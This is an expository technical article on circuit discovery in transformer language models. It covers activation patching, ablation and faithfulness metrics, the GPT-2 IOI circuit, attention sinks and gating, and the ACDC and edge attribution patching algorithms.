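# Circuit discovery in transformer language models: stable edges and context-dependent pathways

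## Circuits, edges and what can vary with context

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Much of the work on language models concerns circuits, which are small parts of the network that each carry out most of the computation behind one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. To find a circuit, researchers typically run the model on many prompts that call for the behaviour, disrupt connections one at a time, and keep those whose disruption spoils the answer.

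A discovered circuit is usually an average over the prompts used to find it. Some of its connections may play the same role in every prompt, while others may matter only for certain words or sentence patterns, and a diagram of the circuit looks the same either way. A circuit found on sentences about books and tables explains little if half of its connections stop mattering when the sentence is about dogs.

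### A transformer as a graph

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Each of its layers contains attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the circuit literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block.

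Every component adds its output to a running sum of vectors at each token position, the residual stream, and every later component takes its input from that sum. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $f$ is the output of its MLP block. Unroll the equation and the stream at any depth is just the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier components have added. The stream does no processing of its own, which is why Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel.

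The residual stream is a sum, so we can split any component's input into contributions, one from each earlier component. An edge is one of these contributions. Edges can skip layers because a vector that a head adds in layer 2 is still part of the sum in layer 11. The nodes of the graph are the components, the token embeddings at the start and the logits at the end.

Attention heads complicate the count slightly because each head uses its input in three ways. It computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head puts on that position (the more strongly it "attends" there), and the head outputs a weighted mix of the values. Researchers therefore often draw three edges into a head where they would draw one into an MLP block. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (Wu and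 Barez, 2026, *Query Circuits*), about 96% of which run into attention heads. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, still a small model, has 386,713.

These edges exist whatever the prompt. Each component reads the stream through one learned matrix and writes to it through another. Multiplying the writer's output matrix by the reader's input matrix gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which directly measure how much the later component picks up of what the earlier one wrote. Training fixes these matrices, so the virtual weights are the same for every prompt (setting aside a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each read). Only the activity along an edge can vary, meaning the vector that the earlier component writes and what the later component does with it. In contrast, the model computes a head's attention weights afresh for each prompt. When people say that a connection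 "switches on", they mean activity on an existing edge.

### Paired prompts and activation patching

Circuit studies use narrow tasks with an answer that is easy to score. Four of them recur in the work on context dependence:

- Indirect object identification (IOI): after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should output "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.
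- Subject-verb agreement: after "The book on the table" the model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The books on the table" the reverse.
- Greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should favour two-digit endings above 32.
- Literal sequence copying: after a sequence of the form A B C D … A B C, the model should output D, the token that followed the same run earlier.

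Researchers produce prompts in bulk from templates, fixed sentence patterns whose slots take different names, nouns or years.

The agreement task shows how the main experimental tool works. Let "The book on the table" be the clean prompt, which calls for the behaviour, and "The books on the table" the corrupted prompt, which matches it except for the detail that decides the answer. Score the model by the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are", and suppose that this comes to +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. Activation patching then takes three runs:

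1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save those outputs too.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with its value from the corrupted run. Let everything downstream compute as usual and read off the new score.

If the score drops from +4 to +1, the component was carrying much of the information that the subject is singular. If the score stays the same, either the component has no role in this choice or something else compensated for the change.

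A positive result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and need a verb next, so a component that handles either feature behaves the same in both runs and patching cannot detect it. Changing "table" to "tables" would instead test how the model handles a distracting noun, since the correct verb stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching supports no claim about the model's behaviour outside the prompts used. A single patching result therefore cannot establish that an edge is stable.

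Overwriting a component's output changes the input of everything downstream. Edge patching changes only the component's contribution to one later component. Path patching extends this to a chain of components. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used path patching to replace what the MLP block of layer 10 sends directly to the logits, while layer 11 still received the original output. Any change in the answer therefore had to come through that direct connection.

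### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation removes the contribution of a component or edge by replacing it with another value. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the contribution's average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its value on some other prompt. Patching from the corrupted run is therefore a form of resample ablation.

Replacing a component's output with zeros removes all of it, including constant parts that later components may depend on, and *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that this gave noisy results. An average over equal numbers of singular and plural prompts keeps what the prompts have in common but blurs whether the subject is singular or plural. Resampling from "The books on the table" supplies the wrong number, which pushes the model towards "are".

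An edge can belong to the circuit under one ablation method but not under another. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which is identical for every input. Zero ablation removes that information and makes the output wrong. Resample ablation replaces it with the same information from another input, so the edge looks useless. They conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself define a best circuit, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task.

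With ablation in hand, the definition of a circuit becomes exact enough to test. It is a small set of edges that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task when the researcher ablates all the others. Faithfulness is the measure of "most", and there are several versions. One divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Another, the normalised faithfulness score, also subtracts the model's score on corrupted prompts:

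$$\frac{L(\text{circuit, clean}) - L(\text{model, corrupted})}{L(\text{model, clean}) - L(\text{model, corrupted})}$$

Suppose the circuit alone scores +3 on the book prompt, where the full model scored +4 and −4. The first version gives 3/4, or 75%, and the second gives 7/8, or 87.5%, for the same circuit and run. Evaluators must also choose which edges to keep. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) separates edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has a selected one and so tests a larger network than the selected circuit.

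A faithful circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, at least on the prompts tested. Showing that it is also necessary takes a separate test, and the greater-than study ran both. Hanna and colleagues made corrupted prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01. They scored the model by the probability it gives to valid end years minus the probability it gives to invalid ones. When the true year could reach the output only through the circuit's paths, the score fell from 81.7% to 72.7%, a modest loss given that most of the model received the wrong year. When instead the circuit's components received the corrupted prompts and the rest of the model received the normal ones, the score fell to −36.6%.

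The two tests can give different results when components back each other up. In a toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda, components A and B both feed C. If C needs both inputs, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in a corrupted run has no effect. If C needs only one input, restoring either one recovers the behaviour, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other is intact. A researcher who corrupts components one at a time would therefore dismiss both A and B. Passing a sufficiency test also does not show that a circuit is unique, since other pathways may be equally sufficient. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this argument about patching in general.

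### The 2022 IOI circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand for IOI in GPT-2 small. The model is very good at the task, scoring the right name above the repeated one on 99.3% of prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The researchers started at the logits and traced backwards, asking at each step which heads influenced the heads they had already found. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

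| Class of head | Role on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
| --- | --- |
| Duplicate Token Heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
| Previous Token Heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction Heads | Use that copy to reach the same result as the Duplicate Token Heads by another route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | At the last token, pick up the information about "John" and steer the Name Mover Heads away from him |
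| Name Mover Heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | Push against the name they attend to, lowering the model's confidence |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | Take over the copying if an experimenter removes the Name Mover Heads |

Together, the heads find the name that occurs twice, discard it and output the other one. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every other head, using averages over prompts with three unrelated names. They did not ablate the MLP blocks in that test, and ablating all the MLP blocks after the first layer destroys the behaviour, so the 26 heads explain only the attention heads' part in it.

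They also tested for completeness, meaning that deleting the same heads from the circuit and the full model should degrade both similarly. Deleting random sets of heads or whole classes of heads produced small gaps between the two. A greedy search for the worst case found sets that produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Components outside the circuit could evidently perform the task too, as the paper acknowledges.

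Later work was less careful about this, calling the circuit "the IOI circuit" and even using it as a reference for testing other methods. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) evaluated ACDC, the discovery algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, partly by how well it recovered circuits from earlier papers, including the IOI circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues object to the word "the" because it implies that there is one stable circuit for each model and task.

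A re-measurement by Miller and colleagues gives some reason to agree with them. When they kept exactly the edges and token positions that the circuit specifies, the median faithfulness was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit produced a larger logit difference in favour of the right name than the whole model did. Under the original style of ablation, the score was systematically higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. It also varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. These outliers are probably unimportant, since the ratio becomes very large when the model's own logit difference is near zero. The name-order effect is harder to dismiss. The same 26 heads account for the behaviour better in one sentence pattern than in another, and the 87% is an average over both.

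### Four meanings of "the edge changes with context"

The weights between two components are the same in every context, so a claim that an edge depends on context has to be about the model's activity or the researcher's procedure. Papers use "depends on context" to mean four different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

When an edge is said to vary with context, this most often means that a discovery algorithm selected it on one dataset but not on another. Such algorithms keep very few edges (ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 for the greater-than task), so an edge whose effect is near the cut-off can be selected on one dataset and dropped on another even if the model does nothing different. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez's algorithm failed to find a faithful circuit from the prompt, but it found small circuits from paraphrases that recovered the model's behaviour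 on the original. They attribute the failure to noise in the edge scores and to the fact that those scores ignore combinations of edges. A difference in selection is therefore a reason to investigate further, but only weak evidence that the model is doing something different.

A stronger claim is that the edge's causal effect differs between prompts: ablating it changes the answer on some and does nothing on others. Task-wide scores hide this. The usual score for an edge $e$ is an average over the prompts $q$ in a dataset $D$,

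$$a_e = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\big(L(q \text{ with } e \text{ corrupted}) - L(q)\big)$$

where $L$ is a performance measure such as the logit difference. An edge that costs the model 2 points on half the prompts and nothing on the rest scores −1. So does an edge that costs 1 point on every prompt. If corrupting an edge hurts by 2 points on one half and helps by 2 on the other, it scores zero and may drop out of the circuit altogether. One could imagine an agreement edge of the first sort, which matters in "The book on the table" because a second noun stands between subject and verb, and is idle in "The book". Only scores for separate prompts, or separate groups of prompts, would reveal it.

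An edge can also matter equally in every context but carry different content. Any useful edge does this in a trivial sense, since one that transmits the subject's number must transmit "singular" for "book" and "plural" for "books". The more interesting cases are edges that carry different kinds of information, and the standard example is the edges from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues found two signals on these edges, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. They separated the two using prompts in which one signal pointed the wrong way, and found that both had an effect but position had the larger one. If the balance between the signals shifted from one sentence pattern to another, the circuit diagram would not change, because it shows only that the edges exist.

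Finally, an edge can be called context-dependent because it matters only after another part of the model has been ablated, as with the connections of the Backup Name Mover Heads. Ablating such an edge has little effect in the intact model but worsens the answer once the main route is disabled. Since the experimenter changes the model and keeps the prompt the same, this is evidence of redundancy but does not show that the edge responds to changes in the prompt.

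### Counting shared edges

Researchers usually start comparing circuits by measuring their overlap, commonly with the Jaccard index. This is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, they contain 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 different edges between them, so their index is 60/140, or about 0.43. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits.

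The scores are lower than intuition suggests. Those circuits score 0.43, although each contains 60% of the other's edges. That is still far above chance, since two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would share less than one edge on average. The score also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. A 100-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 300-edge circuit scores only 0.33.

The index also gives every edge the same weight, because it measures only which edges were selected. The 40 edges unique to each circuit might all have barely cleared the cut-off, or they might include the one edge essential to the behaviour, and the score would be 0.43 in both cases. The main dispute is whether two circuits with a low score really compute the answer differently, and settling it takes causal tests such as running each circuit on the other's prompts.

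## How a transformer can switch a connection on or off

The weights behind an edge are the same on every prompt, so an edge can depend on context only if some other part of the computation responds to the input. Most of this dependence comes from the softmax inside each attention head and the nonlinearity inside each MLP block. Both make the effect of one contribution depend on the other contributions.

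### Softmax as a gate

For a head at position $i$, the score of position $j$ is a scaled product of the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$. The softmax function turns the scores into the weights $A_{ij}$ on the values $v_j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $o_i$ is the head's output. The exponentials turn modest differences in score into large differences in weight. With two positions and scores of 4 and 0, the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02. Suppose the 4 comes entirely from a vector that an earlier head wrote at the first position. Without that vector, both scores would be 0 and both weights would be 0.5.

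Whether ablating an edge that directs a head's attention harms the output depends on the values the head reads. Suppose a head at the last token of "The book on the tables" attends to the nouns and copies their number, with singular as +1 and plural as −1. With the edge intact, the head puts weights of 0.98 on "book" and 0.02 on "tables" and outputs 0.96. If ablating the edge makes the weights equal, the head outputs 0 and the subject's number is lost. In "The book on the table" both nouns are singular, so the head outputs 1 either way. Ablation therefore does harm only in the first sentence, even though the edge carries the same vector and shifts attention by the same amount in both.

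The effect of removing an edge also depends on what else contributes to the score. If a second head adds another 4 to the score of "book", the weight on "book" starts at 0.9997, and removing either contribution only lowers it to 0.98. Each edge therefore looks useless when ablated alone, which is one way redundant components mask each other's effects.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

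The query and the key are both sums of contributions from earlier components, so (setting normalisation aside) the score is a sum over pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_a \sum_b q_i^{(a)} \cdot k_j^{(b)}$$

where $q_i^{(a)}$ is what component $a$ contributes to the query and $k_j^{(b)}$ is what component $b$ contributes to the key. A key contribution therefore does nothing unless the query contains something that matches it. The score of 4 might come from a "subject" marker in the key at "book" and a matching vector in the query at the last token, and deleting either would remove all of it. Some methods for tracing circuits on single prompts look for such pairs by decomposing the matrix that multiplies queries with keys.

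Edges into the value behave more simply because the head is linear once the attention weights are fixed. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, merge the value and output matrices into a single linear map that the head applies at every position before taking the weighted sum. If an earlier component changes the value at "tables" by 1, the head's output changes by 0.02 when the head is attending to "book" and by 0.5 when its attention is evenly split. Value edges determine what the head copies, and query and key edges gate them by determining where it attends.

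In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads act on the Name Mover Heads' queries, while the name "Mary" reaches the output through the Name Mover Heads' values.

### Attention sinks

Softmax weights always add up to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing, even at tokens where any contribution from it would make the prediction worse. Trained models get around this by putting the surplus attention on a sink, usually the first token of the text, whose value vector is close to zero. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, measured these value vectors across several models and found that setting the first token's value to exactly zero costs almost no performance. The head's output is then approximately

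$$o_i \approx (1 - A_{i,\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $\tilde{A}$ stands for the attention weights rescaled to add up to one without the sink. The factor in front acts as a gate on the whole head. Add a sink with a score of 8 to the two positions with scores of 4 and 0, and the sink takes about 98% of the attention. The other two positions share the rest in the same ratio as before, and the output shrinks to less than 2% of its former size.

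In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with one attention head and one MLP block on a task that requires switching a connection on and off. After most characters in their synthetic text, the next character follows letter-pair statistics taken from Shakespeare. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character instead copies the one before the trigger. The head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start-of-text token everywhere else. Zeroing the head made copying worse than random guessing but left the letter-pair predictions unaffected. Zeroing the MLP block brought the letter-pair predictions close to random, while copying stayed well above chance.

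This is clean causal evidence that a head can be active at some tokens and dormant at others, although the model was trained on a task that rewards this behavior. In a real language model, Llama 2-7B, Guo and colleagues report a head (layer 16, head 25) that is active on GitHub data and dormant on Wikipedia.

It is less clear how typical such heads are. Fu and colleagues averaged the gate $1 - A_{\text{sink}}$ over all tokens in a dataset and found that a few heads in each model had high averages while many had very low ones. In their own 2-billion-parameter models, the same heads were active on every dataset they compared. They also cite earlier studies in which zeroing more than a quarter of the heads preserved accuracy. These results suggest that many heads are off nearly everywhere regardless of context, but averages can hide context-dependent switching. A head that switches on only at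 a few kinds of token, as in the Shakespeare task, would also have a low average on every dataset that contains those tokens at similar rates.

A dormant head's outgoing edges carry almost nothing, and changes to the values it reads make almost no difference, but its query and key edges can still matter a great deal because they send its attention to the sink. In the example above, removing the contribution behind the sink's score of 8 makes the head put 96% of its attention on the position that scored 4, so it writes a signal that the intact model suppresses. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, at the layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over its last 64 positions hurt the model more than zeroing the head. Ablating an edge can therefore hurt the model because the edge was suppressing a head's output.

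### Gates built into recent models

Some newer models have an explicit off switch. Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, multiply each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the residual stream at the current token:

$$o_i' = \sigma(x_i w)\, o_i$$

where $x_i$ is the normalised residual stream, $w$ is a learned vector for that head and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. They compared more than 30 variants. In the 15-billion-parameter baseline, 46.7% of attention went to the first token, and their best gate cut this to 4.8%. The gate values averaged only 0.116, so at a typical token most of what the heads compute never reaches the residual stream. Sensitivity to the input turned out to be essential. A learned gate with the same values at every token left 36.4% of attention on the first token, and a gate that all heads shared left 30.1%.

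OpenAI's GPT-OSS models instead add a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which acts as a sink with no value vector. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to multiplying the output of ordinary attention by a sigmoid gate. The gate's input is the log of the summed exponentials of the head's scores, minus the learned constant. This gate opens when the head's query strongly matches a key, whereas the Qwen gate can respond to anything in the residual stream at the current token.

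For circuit analysis, a Qwen-style gate adds a fourth input to each head beside the query, key and value, so an earlier component can switch the head off without changing its attention. Researchers can also read the gate directly, which makes the switching easier to observe. The gate does not fully explain the switching, however. Fu and colleagues point out that ordinary tokens may still absorb surplus attention in gated models, and that in DeepSeek-V4, which has a GPT-OSS-style sink, the first token can still receive a substantial share.

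According to Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use the explicit gate. Only a quarter of the layers in Qwen3.5 use full attention (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). There is no standard replacement for the older architecture. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 documented model releases up to September 2026 and finds that attention designs still vary. Circuit results from GPT-2 come from a model in which heads can switch off only through their attention patterns, while some current models have other ways to switch heads off.

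### The MLP nonlinearity as a gate

An MLP block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each of the intermediate numbers is a neuron. In the simplest version the function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose one attention head contributes +2 to a neuron's input and another contributes −3 on some prompts and 0 on the rest. When the second head contributes 0, the neuron outputs 2, and ablating the first head's edge reduces the output to 0. When the second head contributes −3, the neuron already outputs 0, and ablating the first head's edge changes nothing. Ablating the second head's edge on those prompts would raise the output to 2.

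GPT-2 uses a smoother function, so its neurons switch off gradually. Many recent open models use SwiGLU, which computes two numbers per neuron and multiplies them, so one part of the input directly scales another. In both cases, each neuron is gated separately. An edge into an MLP block in GPT-2 small feeds 3,072 neurons, and on a given prompt it may have an effect through some of them but not others.

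### Whole heads or single connections

A sink or an output gate switches a whole head on or off. In *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention*, a preprint from November 2026, Xiao, Meng and colleagues argue that standard transformers cannot disconnect two heads from each other at a given token while both stay active.

They call each head's output a writer and each of its query, key and value inputs a reader. At one token, reader $j$ receives

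$$u_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\, o_i\, \bar{C}_{ij}$$

where $o_i$ is the output of writer $i$, $\bar{C}_{ij}$ is the fixed matrix of virtual weights between the two, and $c_{ij}$ is a number that may change from token to token. These numbers form a table, the wiring matrix, with a row for each writer and a column for each reader. The claim is that in a standard transformer every entry is a product $c_{ij} = g_i\, g'_j$ of one gate for the writer and one for the reader. The rows of such a table are all multiples of a single row, so its rank (the "wiring rank") is at most one.

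The proof assumes that the model normalises the residual stream before each attention layer, that each head is either on or off at a token (contributions below a threshold count as zero), and that no MLP block does the routing. Normalisation first subtracts the mean, which is a fixed linear operation that the virtual weights can absorb. It then rescales the result by a factor $\lambda$, which depends on the input but is the same for every writer's contribution at that token. After that, only which heads are on can vary. We can therefore set $g_i$ to $\lambda$ if writer $i$'s head is on and to 0 otherwise, and set $g'_j$ to 1 or 0 in the same way. The table is the product of the two.

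Two writers and two readers are enough to show what this rules out. Suppose that a token calls for writer 1 to reach only reader 1 and writer 2 to reach only reader 2:

$$\text{wanted: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{available: } \begin{pmatrix} g_1 g'_1 & g_1 g'_2 \\ g_2 g'_1 & g_2 g'_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two wanted connections work only if all four gates are nonzero. But then $g_1 g'_2$ and $g_2 g'_1$ are nonzero too, so each reader also receives the other writer's output. Training could set the virtual weights of the two unwanted connections to zero, but that would remove those connections at every token, including tokens where they are needed.

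Spare heads solve this problem. If each reader has two copies, one head that receives only from writer 1 and one that receives only from writer 2, the model can produce any pairing by switching on the right copies. Xiao and colleagues prove that if each reader must be able to receive from any one of $w$ writers, independently of the other readers, two readers need about $\log_2 w$ heads each. With as many readers as a full layer has, the number of heads needed per reader grows in proportion to $w$.

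If real models are close to this picture, a context-activated pathway should mostly involve different heads switching on in different contexts, and much less often the same two active heads connecting and disconnecting. However, the theorem does not guarantee that edges are stable, because it only concerns whether a contribution arrives. In the example of the book and the tables, the contribution arrived in both sentences but mattered in only one.

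### What Loom Attention changes

Xiao and colleagues' alternative, LoomFormer, gives each token a second residual stream, which is a small memory of numbered slots. Each head uses one vector to specify the slots it writes its output to, and similar vectors to specify the slots it reads its query, key and value from. The strength of a connection is the dot product of the reader's vector and the writer's. The model recomputes these vectors at every token, so connections can change from one token to the next. For example, two heads can write to separate slots and two later heads can each read from one of them, then swap slots at the next token. In the largest model, which has 64 slots, the wiring rank can reach 64.

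Their 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the same 300 billion tokens as Pythia, an older family of open models. It averaged 59.9% on ten benchmarks without examples in the prompt, compared with 56.3% for Pythia-2.8B and 59.9% for Pythia-12B. With five examples, it averaged 61.6%, compared with 60.8% for Pythia-12B. It needs 2% more arithmetic than the standard model of its size, but it ran at about 86–91% of that model's speed at inference.

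Rewiring explains only part of these large gains. In an ablation on 432-million-parameter models, a model with the same slot vectors at every token kept 56% of the improvement over a standard transformer. A model that could also gate each writer's contribution at each token kept 66%. By this measure, choosing connections individually accounts for at most about a third of the gain, and the extra memory and gating account for most of it.

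In the deeper half of Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary transformer, only 22.9% of heads were on at an average token, compared with 74.4% in LoomFormer. A head counted as off if its highest attention weight fell on one of the first two tokens or on a sink such as a full stop or line break. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as heads switching off when their fixed inputs aren't useful at a token. That fits the theorem, but it is hard to rule out that LoomFormer has less need of sinks.

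The researchers also followed the rewiring on one prompt, a list of countries and capitals ending in "Germany:", where the model gave "Berlin" a probability of 0.65. At "Germany", one head in layer 13 fed keys in layer 19 and another fed values. At the colon, layer 19 stopped reading from both and read from other heads instead. When they made layer 19 reuse its read vectors from "Germany" at the colon, the probability fell to 0.54. Doing the same in all layers lowered it to 0.41. The rewiring therefore helps on this prompt, though the model does fairly well without it.

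### Routes that the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, two heads are connected if their gates and virtual weights are nonzero, regardless of which vector the writer sends. This is a serious limitation, because a head's output is a vector (of 80 numbers in Pythia-2.8B) and different readers can respond to different parts of it. Suppose reader 1 responds only to the first number and reader 2 only to the second. If writer 1 sends (3, 0) and writer 2 sends (0, 3), then writer 1 affects only reader 1 and writer 2 affects only reader 2. Gating whole heads could not produce this pattern. At another token, the writers could send (0, 3) and (3, 0) instead, which would reverse the pairing.

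Ordinary attention can produce such changes, since what a head writes depends on which token it copied from. But this ties the destination to the content, so the model would have to store the same information in two forms to be able to send it to either reader. Some of Qiu and colleagues' gates make the choice of reader explicit. Their best variant has a separate gate for every number in a head's output, so it can block the part that one reader uses and pass the part that another uses.

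A transformer can also switch a connection by moving information between tokens. The proof covers the wiring at a single token, but a head takes its keys and values from many positions, where different writers may be on. If writer 1 is active at "book" and writer 2 at "tables", a later head receives one or the other through its values depending on where it attends. The on/off labels also fit keys and values poorly. A head can attend to the sink at "book", and so be labeled off there, yet use its key and value from "book" three tokens later. The rank limit still holds at each token, since the readers' gates can take any values, but we can conclude little from it about a pathway that spans several positions.

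MLP blocks can do the job too. Xiao and colleagues give a construction in which a few ReLU neurons copy a number $z$ when a control signal $p$ is 1 and output zero when it is 0:

$$\text{ReLU}(z - \Lambda(1-p)) - \text{ReLU}(-z - \Lambda(1-p))$$

where $\Lambda$ is at least as large as $z$ can get in either direction. With $z = 3$ and $\Lambda = 10$, the result is 3 − 0 when $p = 1$ and 0 − 0 when $p = 0$. One such unit for each number on each connection allows any wiring pattern at all. The cost is enormous: routing every earlier head to every reader in a layer this way would take as many parameters as all the preceding layers, multiplied by the number of heads per layer. But that is the price of being able to choose among all possible patterns, and a model that needs to switch a handful of connections would pay far less. Xiao and colleagues do not prove that MLP routing has to be expensive,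 so how much of it trained models do is an empirical question.

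## How discovery algorithms choose edges

GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges can form $2^{32{,}491}$ circuits, far too many to compare, so every discovery method uses shortcuts. Most methods evaluate edges one at a time, and the five main ones all combine results from many prompts before selecting edges. These methods can therefore omit an edge that the model relies on only in some contexts.

### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

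ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full model and removes edges greedily. It measures the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities $P$ and the circuit's probabilities $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The algorithm then works as follows:

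1. Sort the components from the output back to the input, and start with a circuit $H$ that contains every edge.
2. Take one edge $e$ into the current component and replace its activity with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Recompute the divergence, averaged over all the prompts. If it has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge, and to the next component once every edge into this one has had its turn.

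With $G$ for the full model, an edge goes if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

The threshold limits each removal separately, so small losses can add up. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.0016 on Pythia-70m, which has 1,324 edges in their graph, and the total divergence reached 0.24. Their formula compares the total divergence with the threshold, but the values they report fit only the per-removal rule. The threshold also determines the circuit's size, which changed by a factor of two to three in the same study when they moved to the next threshold up or down.

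ACDC tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place, so the order of testing can matter. If two edges do the same job, ACDC can remove the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues test the edges into a component from later layers to earlier ones, and report that the order affected their results on one task, a form of copying called induction.

ACDC is slow because each test needs a forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) on every prompt. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, found that it took more than five hours on GPT-2 small with 200 IOI prompts and more than eleven with 400, using one H100 GPU. Bayat Makou and colleagues' whole extraction pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours to produce 75 circuits from five models of at most 1.4 billion parameters.

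ACDC's typical failure is to miss components that push against the right answer. If a researcher scores circuits by logit difference, removing a Negative Name Mover Head improves the score, so ACDC removes it. Conmy and colleagues could not recover these heads with logit difference, and with KL divergence they recovered them only at very small thresholds.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it ablated edges with values from corrupted prompts, but it recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation at any positive threshold.

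### Edge attribution patching: estimating every effect at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the thousands of separate tests with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ by

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ measures how fast the performance measure $L$ changes as the input to $v$ changes. The product estimates how much corrupting the edge would change $L$, assuming $L$ varies linearly with that input. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so scoring every edge on a pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. The researcher then ranks the edges by absolute score and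 keeps the top $k$.

Transformers are nonlinear, especially where they switch connections on and off. In the earlier example, a head reads the subject's number in "The book on the tables". An edge that adds 4 to the attention score of "book" raises the head's output from 0 to 0.96. At a score of 4 the softmax has almost levelled off, so the output changes by only about 0.035 per point of score. EAP multiplies this slope by −4 and predicts that removing the edge would lower the output by 0.14, but the true drop is 0.96, almost seven times as large.

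The estimates can also be too high. On a small model that completes Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with the effects measured by activation patching. The correlation was fairly weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the fitted line suggested that EAP overstated the effects by a factor of about two. EAP also can't use KL divergence as its measure. The intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum, so every gradient at that point is also zero.

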